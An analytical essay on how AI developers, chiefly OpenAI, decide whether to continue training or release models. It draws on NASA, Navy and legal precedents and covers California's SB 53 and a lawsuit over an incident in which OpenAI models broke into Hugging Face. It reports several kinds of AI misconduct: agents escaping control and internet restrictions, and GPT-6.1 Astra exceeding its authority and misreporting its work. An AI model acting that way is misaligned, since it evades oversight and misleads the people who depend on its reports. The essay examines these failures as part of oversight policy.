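OpenAI set out its approach in two documents in the autumn of 2026, one on training and one on the whole path to release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

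The argument has to cover whether training has given the model bad habits, for instance by rewarding it for cheating. It also has to cover whether the model could get out of the isolated systems where it runs, and whether monitors would detect bad behaviour in time. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set period, the run should pause automatically.

The guidelines include an answer to Leveson's objection. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague who did not write the safety case must write a dissent, looking for holes in the case and estimating the risk separately. The team running the training must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a senior leader to be personally accountable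 for each run, with consequences in performance reviews. If someone discovers a problem that undermines a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

This is much better than the Nimrod arrangement, where nobody had the job of disagreeing. Because each reviewer has a veto, a chief scientist with a serious doubt doesn't have to win over the others. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praises the list and wants more people to have vetoes, including board members and technical staff. He doubts that completing the list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

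The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI described the rest in November. During training, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model moves through the reviews from research to use by employees and then to wider release, it gets access to more people and systems, and OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own good behaviour and the controls around it.

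At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the answer, and a board committee may oversee it. The public can therefore see what the company considers and which officials are involved, but whether protections are "sufficient" is a judgement, and two careful reviewers could disagree about the same model.

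In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. The model was better than earlier ones at persevering with difficult tasks, and OpenAI could have argued that this made up for its failings. The decision is good evidence that someone at OpenAI can block a release. But Jain's statement did not say where the bar was or how far below it the model fell, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the next model has cleared the same bar or a lower one.

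Outside assessors may help with this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes four claims that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, will examine from inside OpenAI. For example, it will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI says this work complements its safety cases.

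### What still has to be fixed in advance

A written safety argument can address a danger that no rule mentions, such as hydrogen collecting under a roof. It can also spare a company from obeying a limit that makes no sense for its product. But outsiders can't check a decision based on such an argument as easily as they can check a leak rate. They need the evidence, the expertise to understand it and several days to read it, and they may still disagree.

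It is also much harder to tell when a company has broken a promise to make a good argument. The company can call a weak argument strong and go ahead without a waiver, leaving no identifiable moment when it departed from its policy.

Fixed rules about the argument itself can recover some of what is lost when a written argument replaces fixed thresholds. A rule against accepting any safety case with open hazards would have blocked the Nimrod's, and enforcing it would have required only counting them. OpenAI's vetoes and Anthropic's publishing schedule are rules of this kind, because an outsider with access to the records could check whether each company had followed them. Such rules make it harder to proceed without a good argument, though they don't guarantee one.

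Fixed thresholds can also determine when a safety argument is due. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI wants the industry to agree on a series of capability thresholds, and wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would first have to show that they can monitor the model well enough. This would leave the content of the argument open but prevent developers from postponing it until after the model was built.

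It may be most useful to fix in advance which results would defeat the safety argument. The hydrogen engineer could write, before the trials, that the pump will not ship if the detector takes longer than a minute to react to gas under the roof. Similarly, OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested and setting specific levels at which this blocks further progress. If a developer publishes such a level before it has the results, outsiders who cannot judge the whole safety case can still check whether this part has failed.

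## What makes written criteria hold when there is pressure to release?

Suppose a developer has published a rule that a certain test result will block the release of its next model, and the model gets that result in launch week. Someone still has to stop the launch, and that person usually works for the company that wants it and may also have the power to change the rule.

### Taking waivers away from the programme

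NASA had a similar arrangement before it lost Columbia in 2003. The shuttle programme's managers answered for the schedule and the budget, and they could waive technical requirements that were holding up the schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that a technical authority outside the programme control the technical requirements and all waivers of them. The authority would decide which events counted as anomalies and would check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

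CAIB took the idea partly from the US Navy, which created a certification programme called SUBSAFE after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The manager in charge of building a submarine can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has already found acceptable. An admiral told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, but only one in the 40 years since, the Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. Few safety reforms have a record this good, although SUBSAFE doesn't explain the whole difference, because some of the early boats were primitive.

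NASA adopted a weaker version. In 2005 it gave the authority to its chief engineer, who issued warrants allowing individual engineers to set requirements and approve departures from them. The next year it moved the authority into its field centres and funded it separately from the programmes. If a programme manager and the technical authority can't agree on whether to accept a safety risk, they take the dispute up through management, as far as the administrator if necessary. The manager may proceed at risk in the meantime, provided the next level of management knows.

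An engineer can therefore require someone more senior to decide on a disputed risk, which Thiokol's engineers could not do in 1986. But the engineer can still be overruled, as the 2006 launch of Discovery showed, whereas CAIB had wanted the technical authority to make the final decision on waivers.

### Starliner

On 5 June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, towards the International Space Station for a planned stay of about a week. The capsule leaked helium, and five of the 28 small thrusters that steer it failed as it approached the station. Controllers got four of them working again, and the capsule docked. Ground tests that summer suggested heat had made a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant, but engineers could not confidently predict how the thrusters would behave on the way home.

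NASA's written limit for this kind of spacecraft was a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew over a whole mission. It was little help, because nobody could calculate the risk reliably without knowing what the thrusters would do. Boeing was confident the capsule could bring the astronauts back. On 24 August, after a review that included its engineering and safety organisations, NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty. It landed two weeks later, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

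Columbia's engineers were told to prove there was a danger before they could get photographs. When NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew, doubt was enough, and officials referred to both lost shuttles when they explained the decision. It also helped that the two astronauts had another way home. Using it meant they spent several extra months in orbit and took two seats from another crew, but wrongly deciding to fly them home on Starliner could have killed them.

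NASA's own investigation, released in February 2026, is much less flattering. Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and the investigators found that inquiries into those failures had often ended before the real cause was identified. NASA still accepted the capsule for a crew. Its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions, and arguments over how to bring the crew home had become unprofessional.

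NASA's technical authority existed throughout. It kept engineers independent of the programme's budget, but the whole agency wanted a second spacecraft, and no internal reporting line could shield them from that pressure.

The investigation also led NASA to apply a written threshold it had ignored. NASA defines its most serious class of accident, a Type A mishap, partly by cost, starting at $2 million. Although this threshold was clear and the flight far exceeded it, NASA declared no mishap for 20 months, until its new administrator, Jared Isaacman, declared one. He said that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the earlier decision.

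### What can the law enforce?

AI developers have no technical authority even as independent as NASA's, so more depends on the law. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework. It must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews the thresholds and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively itself.

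The company, not the state, sets the thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under a law like this, the acid-pump company could raise its leak limit on Thursday, ship on Friday and give its reasons the following month. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

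Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under California's frontier AI law, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. One California State Assembly analysis records that amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, and another describes an earlier version that required annual outside audits from 2030. Illinois has since gone further with a law signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits from 2028 and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

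California's amendments also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Loss of control over a model now counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. That part of the definition would not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because nobody was physically hurt. Another part covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Airlines and reactor operators must report many events that hurt nobody, because these events teach lessons with the least harm.

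The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose AI must show that they meet its requirements, either by signing a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way. The code's safety chapter asks companies to define measurable levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk €300 million, which is a much stronger reason to delay a launch than California's $1 million penalty. These powers over general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, so there is hardly any record to judge them by.

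The first big test in California relies mainly on older law. On 16 November, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. An unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 may still matter. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

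California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would come to only $200,000 per defendant if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. The state also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from any misconduct, which could matter far more. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI has been open about the problem and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

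### Does it pay to be vague?

If the law punishes companies for breaking their promises but lets them write those promises, a sensible lawyer will recommend vague ones, such as a promise of "robust" safeguards, which a company can hardly break. A company that instead promises its model will refuse 95 percent of jailbreaks breaks that promise if the model refuses only 94 percent.

There is some evidence that this is happening. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex only because the Preparedness Framework contained a fairly specific requirement. Three months later, OpenAI replaced the Preparedness Framework with its Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes, so SB 53's penalties may no longer apply to the older document's more detailed promises. OpenAI's announcement (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as including "internal practices that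 go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic had already published a separate compliance framework in December 2025.

The companies reasonably explain that they did not write their own policies to fit the statute. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. A company might also stop publishing stricter goals if each one became a legal liability.

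Unfair-competition law, the basis of Bonta's suit, may be a partial remedy because it can reach misleading statements wherever a company makes them, including in a blog post. That discourages false reassurance, though a company could respond by saying less. Aviation has a better solution, since the FAA must approve an airline's minimum equipment list before the airline can use it, and the airline therefore gains nothing by writing a vague one. SB 53 has no such approval step. The EU code comes closer because it requires measurable levels, provided the Commission is willing to reject a framework that lacks them.

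Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law and predicted that audit requirements could return under the next governor. They may return sooner than that. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations in November for new legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

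### Evaluators inside the building

Even a precise promise does little good if outsiders can't check whether the company kept it. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six people from METR have desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three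 access levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ, and Apollo's are among the most detailed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves contacts in advance, and Apollo must involve it before a substantive talk with anyone else |
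| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| What evaluators can say about removals | Whether they think the removals were justified | How the removals affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

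Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A new model might come out during a delay of even a few weeks, and the report would then be too late to affect the release.

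Critics say this is not what Sam Altman promised. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. She says employees "help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

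Limited access has already proved useful, though the critics are right about the gap between the pledge and the terms. METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

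The terms of that pilot were worse than the new ones. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended, and the evaluators could not say independently what OpenAI had removed. Being allowed to describe a removal matters because readers who know that a company has taken out the evidence for a conclusion can discount the conclusion or ask why it was removed.

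No evaluator in either company can block a release. Evaluators can only make it embarrassing, which works best when the evidence can be compared with a written criterion. METR's measurement of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was awkward for the company largely because Anthropic had already given a doubling of the pace as an example of crossing its threshold.

### David Robinson and "iterative deployment"

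David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, which gave him close knowledge of how the company's written criteria work in practice. He resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October published an essay in the Atlantic arguing that the company's culture was broken.

The essay mainly criticises "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* quotes Robinson's complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that an ordinary human mistake can't cause a disaster. thezvi quotes him as saying that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who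 had worked on keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It had done both in the previous two weeks. This shows that OpenAI does sometimes stop, but it doesn't address Robinson's complaint about how much care the company takes between stops.

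Iterative deployment has merit because users find faults that testers miss, and it is better to find them in a weak model than in a strong one. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon called the approach a massive success, and said that if the company has now learned that scaling much further is too dangerous, it learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, regrets helping to spread the idea. Brundage accepts learning from experience but objects to companies releasing products with known flaws, because they ship sooner without learning any faster.

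Brundage's distinction would make a usable release criterion. Before a launch, the company could write down what it expects to learn from real use that it can't learn from more testing. If it expects to learn little, calling the launch iterative deployment doesn't justify it. Even if it expects to learn something important, the launch is justified only when the harm from a fault would be small enough to correct afterwards, as it usually was with the chatbots of 2022.

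Stricter release criteria would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since the model responsible was running a test and had not been released. Robinson's comparison with nuclear power fits this case better than the argument about launches, because a reactor must meet its safety conditions whenever it is running.

How a company would get the culture that Robinson wants is less clear. NASA had decades of experience, formal channels for dissent and the memory of two lost crews, and its managers still let their wish for a second spacecraft influence their engineering. The diagnosis, at least, has support inside OpenAI, where Joshua Achiam agreed publicly that safety practices from other fields are not well enough established in AI.

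SB 53 gives dissenters some legal protection. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But a general complaint that launches come too fast for proper care describes neither a specific danger nor a breach, so a current employee who made it would probably have little protection. That may be one reason people tend to make this complaint after resigning.

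### Which bar did GPT-6.1 Astra miss?

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026, five days before Robinson's essay appeared, that it was cancelling the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the report that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at honesty and staying within its authority. It sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

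Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" sounds like a reference to a written limit. OpenAI had alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it, so the company may well have had a pass mark for release too.

Jain's other remarks sound more like a judgement made at the time. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI was balancing the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour. A fixed limit allows no such balancing, so a pump that leaks 2.3 millilitres an hour fails the 2-millilitre test however well it pumps.

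The published Preparedness Framework doesn't settle whether the decision followed a safety rule, because none of its capability thresholds sets an acceptable rate of lying to users about completed work. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. His description suggests an ordinary product decision at least as much as a safety rule.

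A third possibility is that OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor and would not release one that behaved worse. This rule is sensible and easy to apply because the older model's scores already exist. But if OpenAI ever accepted slightly worse behavior in return for better performance, its standards could drift like the pump engineers' 5 percent tolerance, unless it measured every model against the same fixed scores.

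Outsiders can't tell from the public statements whether anyone had written down a pass mark before the tests. The decision also may not show that OpenAI's criteria hold under pressure, because much of the pressure that week favoured caution. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models the week before, after an agent got past its internet restrictions. Its president was due at the White House the next day, and Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, so customers missed an upgrade but still had a product to use, much as Starliner's crew had another way home. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI called off a launch when there had been no recent scandal and a competitor was well ahead.

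OpenAI could answer most of the remaining questions by publishing the results for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests of honesty and authorisation, along with the pass mark and the date it was set.
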